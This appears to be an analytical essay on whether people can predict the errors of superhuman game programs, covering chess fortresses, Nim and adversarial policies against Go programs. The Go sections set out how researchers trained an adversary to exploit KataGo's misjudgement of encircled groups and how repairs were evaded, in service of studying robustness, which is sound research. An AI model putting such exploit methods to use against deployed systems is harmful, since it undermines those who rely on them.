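A program with limited computing power can still be epistemically efficient relative to a person if we define efficiency to mean that the person can find no correction that makes the program's estimates more accurate. Suppose a program estimates the expected score of chess positions, and its estimates for one recognisable type of position are too high by 0.4 points on average. A person who knows this can subtract 0.4 whenever such a position appears. If the correction makes the estimates more accurate on new positions, the program was not efficient relative to that person. A program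 can meet this definition even if a much faster computer could find a correction that the person cannot.

Training may do little to remove a bias of this kind. If the position type makes up 1% of the training positions, correcting its bias of 0.4 reduces the average squared error by 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016. Correcting a bias of only 0.04 in every position would also reduce it by 0.04² = 0.0016, so training that minimises squared error gives the two corrections equal weight, even though a person would find the large, rare bias far easier to see. These numbers are invented, but they show how a program could become very accurate overall and still make an error that its users can predict.

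The argument also depends on the person and the system starting with the same probabilities. Two people can draw different conclusions from identical evidence because they began with different ideas about what was likely. Yudkowsky recognises part of this when he says that an efficient agent must always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any model used by a human or a human institution. If people could consider a useful hypothesis that the agent could not, they would sometimes predict better than it. A system can therefore have read everything a person has read and still be biased, because its training left it unable to represent the right explanation or made it give that explanation too little weight.

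The derivation also requires the system to report an average, which is the best answer only if the aim is to minimise squared error. Suppose a parcel takes 1 day with 90% probability and 11 days with 10% probability. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 days. A system that minimises absolute error will instead give the median, 1 day. Anyone who knows this can predict that its estimates will be a day too low on average, even though the system has met its objective.

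This bias isn't a mistake by the system's own objective, and Yudkowsky's definition covers only "real" errors. But for a shop that needs the average delivery time, it is an easily predictable mistake. The same goes for a system that deliberately reports something other than its best estimate, like Turing's machine that gets sums wrong to pass for a person.

### Can a system know all of its own biases?

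Under the Arbital page, a commenter tries to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The proof has two premises: an AI will correct any bias that it knows it has, and a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions. Suppose that a human could predict one of these remaining errors. The superintelligence could then predict it too, and would have corrected it already. Since the error remains, no human could have predicted it. (The comment's last line says that a superintelligence cannot be "efficient" at any task, but the argument requires "inefficient".)

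People often fail to correct biases that they know about. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads at their ends, pointing outwards on one line and inwards on the other, and one line looks longer. Measuring the lines does not make the illusion go away, though someone who knows about it can still say that the lines are equal. They might not have time to make that correction if a similar illusion affected a quick movement, such as catching a ball.

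An AI could have the same difficulty if the part that stores information about a bias is separate from the part that acts. A language model might describe a common error accurately when asked and then make that error during a long task. A chess engine usually has nowhere to store the fact that it misjudges a certain type of position, so it can't correct the bias during a game even if its programmers know about it. They may have to change the program or retrain it.

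Some known biases are also not worth correcting. If checking for a rare type of position slowed an engine down in every other position, the check might lose more games than it saved. The programmers could then reasonably leave the error in, and people who knew about it could still predict it. A superintelligence with spare computing power would face this choice less often, but it would still have to decide how to use its time.

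The premise about predicting its own errors is more doubtful, because a system can be better than humans at a task and still fail in some cases where a human succeeds. For example, a system might make 100 errors in a first draft and find 95 of them on review, while a human reviewer finds 20. The human's 20 may still include one of the 5 that the system missed. Ruling this out requires the stronger premise that the system finds every error that any human finds.

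But the proof would have to assume that the system is at least as good as any human in every case, which is almost the conclusion. Once the system has made all the corrections it can, its best prediction of its remaining error is zero. If it predicts that error at least as well as any human can, then no human can improve on a prediction of zero, which is what epistemic efficiency means. So the proof fails if "better" means better on average, and it assumes what it was supposed to show if "better" means at least as good in every case.

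Yudkowsky's original argument relies on the same step when he says that the superintelligence should also be able to use any thought process we could use to predict an overestimate. This is quite plausible for a system that can learn any subject, read human criticism of its work and spend time checking that work. It is much less plausible for a program that only searches chess positions, because a human player can reason about a plan or a barrier on the board without following every sequence of moves. The argument is therefore best read as a description of a sufficiently general system. To find out whether a given system is that general, someone has to look for errors that people can predict.

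### What Arbital concedes about chess programs

Yudkowsky says that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown today outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. He excludes chess programs because, although they play far better than any human, they are not yet so advanced that every move that looks like a mistake to us must be secretly clever. If a human claims to have found a better move than the program's, we don't automatically dismiss the claim the way we would dismiss a supposed secret for predicting large changes in share prices.

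One reader of the page applied this to Google Maps and guessed that a route that looks stupid has perhaps a 40% chance of being stupid. It is common for a tool to be better than its users overall while their objections to it are still often right.

The Arbital page later makes the stronger claim that anyone who isn't a grandmaster with hours to think should treat a modern chess program as instrumentally efficient relative to themselves. It says the program "will not make any mistake that you can understand as a mistake." When the program plays an unexpected move, the ordinary player should conclude that the move is unusually strong or the expected one was unusually weak.

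The time-machine page makes the same point by comparing two generations of chess engines. An engine from 1985 might lose to a moderately strong amateur and have visible habits, such as moving its queen more often than necessary. An ordinary player can't detect any such habit in a 2015 engine without a computer's help. According to Arbital, such a player can explain the engine's moves only by saying that they were likely to lead to a win.

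The concession is compatible with the stronger claim because the concession is about all of humanity and the stronger claim is about ordinary players. The stronger claim goes beyond efficiency, because a person might "understand as a mistake" something they recognise only after seeing what it led to. The claim is also universal, so positions that beginners read correctly and engines misjudge would refute it.

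The argument is much safer as advice about whom to trust. Suppose that an engine makes one bad move in every 1,000, and that an amateur objects to half of its bad moves and 5% of its good ones. In 100,000 moves, the amateur will object to 50 of the 100 bad moves and 4,995 of the 99,900 good ones. Only about 1% of the objections are right, so the amateur should normally trust the engine.

Now suppose that the amateur has learned to recognise a type of position in which the engine plays badly half the time. Over 1,000 moves in such positions, with the same rates of objection, the amateur will object to 250 bad moves and 25 good ones, so about 91% of the objections will be right. The amateur has learned where the engine goes wrong without getting better at chess in general. It can therefore be sensible to trust the engine by default even though people can predict some of its errors.

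According to the page, programs that play chess far better than any human are still not fully efficient relative to humanity. A commenter overlooks this difference in replying that an AI that isn't efficient at chess can't play superhuman chess. The commenter may have meant efficiency relative to an ordinary player, but a high rating doesn't guarantee even that.

### Is "smarter in every way" a useful threshold?

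In the same comments, people disagreed about whether efficiency is worth discussing. It began with Yudkowsky's argument that corporations are not superintelligences, because people can often see when a company is making an obvious mistake. One commenter answered that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, which roughly means being smarter than people in every way. The commenter said those arguments usually concern systems that are smarter in some ways.

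The commenter doubted that anything special happens when a system goes from being smarter in some ways to being smarter in every way. Neither the safety problem nor the system's economic value seems to change in kind at that point. In the commenter's view, efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects of AI but necessary for almost none, the one exception being how hard it becomes for humans to do anything useful. The commenter added that assuming a system is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and was willing to assume, at least as a first step, something like epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

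A reply defended the concept of efficiency, arguing that it is very plausible for a system with enough raw cognitive power and that market prices and game programs are understandable precedents. The reply added that the concept helps distinguish superintelligences from weaker things such as corporations, and gives a short answer to people who predict that a powerful AI will do something foolish when they can think of a better strategy themselves. It conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs.

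The critic seems right about safety and economic value. Yudkowsky himself writes in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* that efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient, but not necessary, for an AI to use any tactic a human can think of and to anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. A system could do great damage with a few strong abilities while still being worse than people at other things. A reader commenting on that page observes that discussions of AI safety often describe the problems as hard precisely for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour.

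The critic's exception is the important case for the question of visible mistakes, however, because finding errors in a stronger system's work is one of the useful things that humans might still do. They lose the ability to predict those errors exactly when the system becomes efficient relative to them. A system can be powerful long before that, so its power alone does not show that people can no longer predict where it will fail. Anyone who predicts that a future AI will make a foolish error needs to explain why the AI would miss a flaw that people can see. Ruling out such errors requires evidence that the AI can find every flaw that people can.

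## Chess positions that people judge better than engines

The engine errors that beginners can recognise most easily involve fortresses, where one side's extra material is not enough to win.

### A fortress on the board

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes a simple fortress in a collection of positions meant to confuse engines. White has a king, a bishop and three pawns, and Black has a king and three pawns. Each white pawn directly faces a black one, so no pawn can advance. A bishop stays on squares of one colour for the whole game. White's bishop moves on light squares and the black pawns all stand on dark ones, so it can never capture them. The white king cannot capture them either, because other pawns protect two of them and Black's king guards the third. Black can draw by moving the king back and forth between two squares.

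A beginner can work this out from the colours of the squares without calculating any moves. The game would still be a draw if White had more bishops on light squares. Zahavy and colleagues also include versions with four and nine bishops, although the nine-bishop version could never arise in a real game because White would have needed eleven pawns.

An engine that searches move by move has no such shortcut. Suppose it searches 40 half-moves ahead (20 moves by each player). White is still a bishop ahead at the end of nearly every line, so an evaluation function that counts material will report a large advantage. The search can find the draw only through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after 100 half-moves (50 by each side) without a capture or a pawn move. This engine will therefore not detect the draw until the players have made 60 such half-moves.

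The online essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position where White has extra rooks that can't achieve anything, yet Stockfish scores it as clearly winning for White until its search reaches the fifty-move draw. In *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, a forum user, Hamster, describes engines that still show a big advantage when the count has reached 80 or 90 half-moves. An ordinary search should easily cover the remaining 10 or 20, so the engines may have been reusing scores they had saved when the count was lower.

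Once the fortress is complete, White can't win whatever the engine plays, so a wrong score does no harm. The harm comes earlier, if the engine trades pieces to reach a fortress that it wrongly scores as a win. The essay describes something like this from a chess puzzle. Its author and a friend spent hours on the puzzle and submitted an answer, which the engine marked as wrong. When they stepped through the engine's line, it ended in a drawn fortress. The author no longer has the position, so nobody can check the story.

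### The Penrose positions

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose proposed a more extreme fortress, hoping to learn what is unique about the human brain. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a king and four pawns. But the queen and rooks are trapped at the edge of the board with no legal moves, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares too. Any other move loses, even capturing one of the trapped rooks.

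Zahavy and colleagues built a set of 53 positions around this puzzle and a similar one by Penrose. They added and removed pieces to make variations, took some fortresses from earlier collections and composed other blocked positions. A program had to estimate the result of each position, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win, and an estimate close enough to the true result counted as correct.

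The tests covered three conventional engines, including Crystal, a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. They also covered AlphaZero and a team of AlphaZero players trained to play differently from one another. In the short test, the conventional engines had 2 minutes per position and the AlphaZero programs had 1 million simulations. In the long test, these limits rose to 20 minutes and 100 million simulations.

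| Program | Correct, short test | Correct, long test |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4% | 32.2% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| Crystal | 54.5% | 58.5% |
| AlphaZero | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Team, main player | 40.9% | 50.3% |
| Team, with a rule for choosing a player | 41.5% | 49.7% |
| Team, if any player is correct | 43.4% | 54.7% |

Of the 53 listed solutions, 46 are draws. Even in the long test, Stockfish 15 got 23 positions wrong, so it must have misjudged at least 16 draws. But the set is a poor test of human understanding, because someone who answered "draw" every time without understanding the positions would score 87% and beat every program in the table. Zahavy and colleagues say that people can solve most of these puzzles, citing earlier writing on chess, but their own experiments compare only programs.

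The scores also depend on how close an estimate has to be to count as correct. Zahavy and colleagues mention tolerances of 0.1 and 0.25, and in a separate experiment they report a score of only 3.64% for AlphaZero on the same set. The stricter tolerance may explain the lower score, since an estimate of 0.7 for a drawn position would be accepted at 0.25 but not at 0.1.

Some of the errors look especially strange to a person. Zahavy and colleagues also tried the positions on a web version of Stockfish, which plays below full strength. It correctly evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two, even though a second bishop on the same colour of square can't do anything the first couldn't.

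A computer can learn to solve these positions. When Zahavy and colleagues let AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzles, without showing it the solutions, its score on the set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. After training on only 36 of the positions, it solved 15 of the 17 held back. But when the 17 held back were Penrose's original puzzle and all its variations, it solved only 2. AlphaZero had learned about particular kinds of blocked position, and little of this carried over to an unfamiliar kind. A person who understands that a bishop can't attack squares of the other colour can apply the idea to any position.

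### What a diverse team added

The team of AlphaZero players shared one network, which received a label telling it which player to be. In training, each player received the reward

(1 − λ) × diversity + λ × game result,

where the diversity term encourages a player to put its pieces on different squares from those of its most similar teammate. For the main player, λ was 1, so it cared only about results.

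In the long test, AlphaZero alone solved 24 of the 53 positions. The team solved 29 if a position counts whenever any member solves it, but that assumes someone already knows which player is right. When a rule used the search results to choose a player, the team did no better than its main player. But on a set of 200 hard puzzles collected by computer-chess enthusiasts, the rule raised the score from 68.4% for the main player to 77.6%. Counting every puzzle that any player solved would give 84.2%.

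So some of AlphaZero's errors depended on which way of playing it happened to learn, and a program of similar strength could avoid them. But the team solved only five more of the 53 positions than AlphaZero did, and it failed on most of the positions that AlphaZero failed on.

### Nim and the rule that self-play misses

A program can also make visible errors when the right move follows from a short rule that it doesn't learn in training. *Impartial Games* studies this in Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

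People have known how to win at Nim since at least 1901. The player mentally splits each heap into ones, twos, fours and eights, using each size at most once, so that 3 becomes 2 + 1 and 9 becomes 8 + 1. A winning move leaves an even number of each size across all the heaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, there are five ones, one two, two fours and one eight. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of 9 to 2, which leaves four ones, two twos and two fours.

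The researchers trained an AlphaZero-style program on a game that starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the starting position, its network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move. A search of more than 4 million simulations did not correct the error, and only about nine of those simulations began with the winning move.

The network became less accurate at telling won positions from lost ones as the game got larger. It was right about 90% of the time with five heaps, a little over 60% of the time with six, and about half the time with seven.

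*Impartial Games* argues that networks struggle with Nim because they have to learn whether a count is odd or even. Removing a single counter can change who is winning, and if one heap is hidden, the others give no clue to the result. In chess, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is winning. A network can improve gradually by learning such partial clues, but Nim offers very few.

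Two further experiments support this explanation, the first more strongly than the second. In the first, the researchers changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. This removed the need to count odds and evens, and the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. In the second, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position. This roughly doubled the accuracy of the program's move choices in the five-heap game but hardly improved its judgement of who was winning. The researchers acknowledge that a different kind of network might do better, since theirs read the heaps in order even though the order makes no difference.

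The Nim program was small and built for the study, so its failures don't show what a superhuman program would do. A person also has to know the rule to notice the mistakes. Still, the failures show that a program trained by self-play can fail to learn a rule that people can teach each other in a few minutes.

The researchers tested Leela for the same weakness with a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning one only 20.7%, but the search found the winning move after examining three positions. A weakness in the network leads to a visible mistake by the engine only if the search fails to correct it, and the search did fail in the case of the missed checkmates.

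### A puzzle that was hard for people too

Leela missed a forced checkmate in Plaskett's puzzle after examining 60 million positions, but this failure is much less embarrassing because people also found the puzzle hard. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created it in 1970, and the English grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. According to *Chess AI*, only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it, during a break in a park. White has to give up pieces while already behind, and to promote pawns to pieces weaker than a queen.

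Stockfish 14 also struggled. After 77 seconds on an ordinary processor, it did not rank the winning first move among its top five, and it took about 18 minutes to rank that move first. Once the experimenters gave Leela the first move, it found the checkmate after searching about 5.5 million positions. Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point, so Leela's difficulty was mainly that it gave the first move too little consideration.

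Tal found the solution without help, so Leela's miss counts as a mistake that humans can see. The comparison isn't quite exact, because Tal solved van Breukelen's original puzzle and Leela failed on a corrected version. Van Breukelen had overlooked a way for Black to escape the checkmate in the original, though White was still winning. Very few people could have pointed out what Leela was missing, while a beginner may see an engine's error about a fortress before the engine has made a move.

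### How much depends on the design

Other engines don't always share these failures. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to evaluate chess positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, their paper, describes a game in which Leela, using a similar network they had trained, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. In one position from that game, Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored its own side 7 pawns ahead. Its score then stayed above 3 pawns for more than 100 moves, although a score of 3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning.

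Monroe and Chalmers gave the same position to their largest network. Without any search, it estimated a 76.3% chance of a draw and gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8%. It learned this without special instruction about fortresses, from games that an earlier version of Leela played against itself.

This counts against the essay's claim that Leela does no better than Stockfish on such positions, though the claim may have been true of older networks or of the positions the essay's author tried. But Monroe and Chalmers chose the game as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the network judges fortresses correctly. They call its understanding humanlike without testing how people judged the position. A person who saw 100 moves pass without progress might well have suspected a draw.

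Stockfish's weakness may persist because its developers had little reason to fix it. The essay's author assumes that Stockfish's many contributors have already tried, but a commenter replies that fortresses are fairly rare and haven't been a priority. Every change to Stockfish must pass a test in which the new version plays a series of games against the old one, and the commenter says that detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

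A rare error can survive because these tests need so many games to detect a small improvement. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250830-1305* (2025) records a small change to how Stockfish uses saved results when the fifty-move count is high. The change passed after 298,260 games, and the results implied a gain of about one Elo point. A fix for fortresses that saved half a point in one game out of every thousand would add only about 0.35 Elo points, and testers would need roughly ten times as many games to detect it with the same confidence. If the extra code slowed the engine even slightly, the fix could make it weaker overall.

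Developers sometimes accept changes that add no strength. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) records one that passed tests designed only to rule out a loss of strength. A fix for fortresses might be accepted in the same way if it didn't weaken the engine. The commenter thinks it would not be very hard to make a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled fortresses properly. Crystal's results suggest that this is too optimistic. Its special code helped considerably in the short test, but with 20 minutes per position, Crystal solved only one more than Stockfish 15.

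The Stockfish team says that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", partly because it adjusts its scores using patterns it finds during the search. The team also says it trained the network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, which could pass on some of Leela's judgement. This is the developers' own assessment, but it is a good reason not to assume that the results for Stockfish 15 apply to today's engine.

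In March 2026, Peter Martan wrote in the forum thread *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* that one composed draw was still hard for engines if they had to score it as exactly equal as well as find the first move. Leela apparently had to see as far as the tenth move to recognise the draw. This was an informal test of a single position, so it doesn't show how either engine would do on a larger set.

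### Visible errors in ordinary play

Self-play had already refuted the claim that a superhuman program makes no visible errors, but it proved only that an error occurs somewhere in a series of games. In a fortress, people can see exactly what the engine has misjudged. Fortresses also count against the claim that people can't foresee any errors. Someone who knows that an engine overrates extra material in blocked positions can compose a new blocked position and reasonably expect the engine to misjudge it. Such predictions are sometimes wrong. When Zahavy and colleagues replaced one of Black's two bishops with three pawns, which are worth about the same, the web version of Stockfish unexpectedly recognised the draw.

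People composed most of these positions to fool computers, so the positions don't refute the claim that people can't see most of an engine's errors. Nobody has measured how often similar errors occur in ordinary games, but they have not stopped engines from improving. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of 2747 for the original Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. This improvement is only indirect evidence that the errors are rare, because rival engines may misjudge the same positions.

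Games between people and engines are more direct evidence. Zahavy and colleagues describe how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in 2008. He blocked the position and offered sacrifices until Rybka pushed too hard for a win and lost. They say that such successes became rarer as engines improved, and when Nakamura tried more recently against a program called Mittens, he drew. A player may know which positions an engine misjudges but lose before reaching one.

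## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

People can rarely steer a top chess engine into a position it misjudges. In Go, however, researchers trained a program that steers other programs far stronger than any human into such positions. The trained program otherwise plays so badly that beginners can beat it.

### Groups, capture and rings

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of a Go board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board. A group is dead when its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even if its stones are still on the board.

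A group can form a closed ring around some enemy stones. The opponent can capture the ring by also surrounding it from the outside and filling its liberties. The owner can often prevent this by capturing the stones inside, breaking through the stones outside, or linking the ring to another group. Such rings are very rare in normal games.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. They trained an adversarial policy, which is a strategy that beats one particular opponent by exploiting its weaknesses and may be poor against everyone else. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary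 could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random settings, so at first it would have lost every game against the full program. The researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it was winning often enough, they moved it to later versions and then let KataGo search more.

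Wang and colleagues' first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules in these matches, dead stones that nobody has captured still count, so KataGo sometimes passed with a seemingly huge lead and lost. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary would lose under realistic scoring, which removes dead stones first. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained with these rules and was set to use them. They then barred KataGo from passing too early. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and they trained a second.

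The second adversary wins by capturing a ring, so its results don't depend on the scoring dispute. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's tree search.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing restriction in the first two rows but not in the last two. Without the restriction, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 visits, and that ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

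They estimated that training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised this to 10%. Either figure makes it unlikely that the adversary became a better Go player than KataGo, and its results against people rule that out.

### How KataGo loses the ring

In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that gradually formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary closed in on the ring from outside over more than 100 moves.

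Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring, and would then have won by a huge margin. The team's Go expert judged that any human of KataGo's normal strength would easily have found a saving move, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one too. In most of the games KataGo loses this way, its estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move just before it.

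The researchers traced the error to the ring itself by changing single stones. In one position, switching the colour of one stone broke the ring but did not change the groups' liberties, their safety or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

More search reduces this weakness but doesn't eliminate it. The expert picked out ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary's traps took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. A person can see the danger with far less calculation, by noticing that the ring is surrounded and counting its liberties.

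### A ranking that goes round in a circle

A Go novice on the team beat the adversary. The researchers also put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, which is novice level. So the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

No set of Elo ratings can describe this. Let A, K and M be the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and an ordinary amateur. A player who usually wins should have the higher rating, so A − K, K − M and M − A should all be positive. But

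(A − K) + (K − M) + (M − A) = 0

whatever the three ratings are, so at least one of the differences must be zero or negative.

The adversary loses to people who have barely learned Go, although its results against KataGo would rate it far above the best human. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate puts it about 620 points above KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with only 512 visits is more than 600 points above the best human. Together, these gaps would put the adversary over 1,200 points above the best human, with an expected score of about 0.999 against that player.

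Ratings work well when players meet a similar mix of opponents who are all trying to play good Go. KataGo's rating correctly predicts that it will beat professionals in normal games, but the rating is less reliable against the adversary, which doesn't play normally.

### A human learns the method

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without computer help. He first builds a small group for the program to surround. He then encircles the ring of stones the program has formed and makes its capture certain before the program reacts. Meanwhile, he has to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

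Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo set up by someone outside the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent virtually every time. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

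Other people have since used the method against several more programs. The adversary program itself did much worse against programs other than KataGo, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. This is probably in part because it kept predicting KataGo's replies whichever program it was playing. People had learned a general idea about rings and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did.

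### One or two pointless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for errors in single positions rather than whole games. They added one or two stones to positions from recorded games, usually in territory that already belonged to one side, so that the stones did not change who was winning. They then tested whether a program that had handled the original position correctly now made a mistake. They used KataGo at a stronger setting, with 800 simulations per move, to check whether the added stones were irrelevant and whether the new move was bad.

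The test of KataGo with 50 simulations used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself. Eleven of the games (58%) yielded a position where KataGo's estimated chance of winning was wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and 13 (68%) yielded one where it chose a losing move. In one example, two pointless stones led KataGo to rescue four of its own stones when it could have captured a much larger group.

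Three amateurs then looked at 100 examples from all the experiments, which covered several programs. They quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of cases. For the errors in choosing a move, they saw the program's original choice alongside its new one. They could tell that the new move was wrong every time the program had played without search, and 70% of the time when it had searched. This shows that amateurs can recognise many of the errors, but not that they would have found the better move on their own.

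Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so the altered record made it look as if KataGo had just chosen to waste a turn. Lan and colleagues found that move order mattered. Averaging the network's output over two orderings of the recent moves reduced the share of games in which one added stone produced a losing move from 84% to 58%. They also acknowledge that they could not steer a program into these positions during a game.

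Their results are weaker evidence about superhuman play than the ring attack is, because 50 simulations is fewer than Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman. But they suggest that Go programs can get other simple things wrong besides rings.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added ring positions he had selected by hand to the program's training, as the starting point for about 0.08% of games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

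Tseng and colleagues tried two other repairs. In one, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo would train against many versions of the attack. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe and then misapply it to large groups. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

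New adversaries beat every repaired program in a large share of games. The last column gives the adversary's total training computation as a share of the program's.

| Repaired program | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
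| Vision transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training and its adversary started from the adversary already trained against KataGo. Not counting that earlier training, the adversary took less computation to train than the transformer did. The transformer was weaker than KataGo, reaching roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The result still rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about rings.

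All the adversaries in the table use rings, but another adversary exploits a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. It sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

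Each repair did stop the attacks that the program had trained against, at least when it could search a little. After the nine rounds, two adversaries trained separately against the final program won most games at 512 visits but only about 5% at 4,096. That program had also become weaker at normal Go, losing 66% of its games to the unrepaired KataGo when both used 4,096 visits. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took about 18 times as much computation as training the program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually be enough to protect the program.

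The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show how well later versions handle rings.

### Finding an error and recognising it

Someone who thinks humans cannot see a superhuman program's mistakes can reply that a machine had to find this one. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals practised and analysed games with it. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them, and their adversary took about a million training games to learn how. If thousands of experienced players missed the flaw for years, it is hard to argue that people could have predicted it.

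People had found some weaknesses themselves, though. The project began after one of the researchers, Michael Dennis, devised a position that KataGo misjudged, and KataGo already had protection against some weaknesses known from earlier programs. But that single position did not give people a method for winning whole games.

The reply is much weaker once a ring is on the board. A player who sees that the ring is in danger needs no help from the adversary, which is a far worse Go player than KataGo. Tseng and colleagues separate the two abilities in their definition of a "human-robust" system. An imagined observer who knows everything chooses when an ordinarily skilled person takes over from the program, so the person doesn't have to work out when the program will go wrong. The program fails the test if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better.

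The word "deliberately" excludes lucky escapes. An early, weak version of KataGo often survived an early form of the attack because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. They base this on expert analysis rather than on tests of amateurs in the critical positions. The adversary's record against the public fits their view, although many of those opponents may have won simply by playing better Go.

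The ring blunder is therefore another visible error, because people can recognise it. When it was first discovered, it was not evidence against the narrower claim that people cannot foresee a superhuman program's errors. It became evidence once the method was public, because Pelrine could then predict KataGo's mistake well enough to build a winning plan around it. KataGo was not efficient relative to a person who knew about rings, although its play had stayed the same.

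The repairs made prediction harder again. After each one, a person could reasonably have guessed that some other ring would still work, and in these tests that guess would have been right every time. But it took another machine search to find out which ring, even though people see the variations as minor and find them about equally easy to defend against.

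## How a weaker judge can show that a stronger system is wrong

A person who disagrees with a stronger system should usually give way, as an amateur should with a chess engine. Suppose the two answer the same yes-or-no questions. The system is wrong in 0.1% of cases and the person in 5%, and their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong where the system is wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one of them has made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the person is right in a disagreement is

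(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

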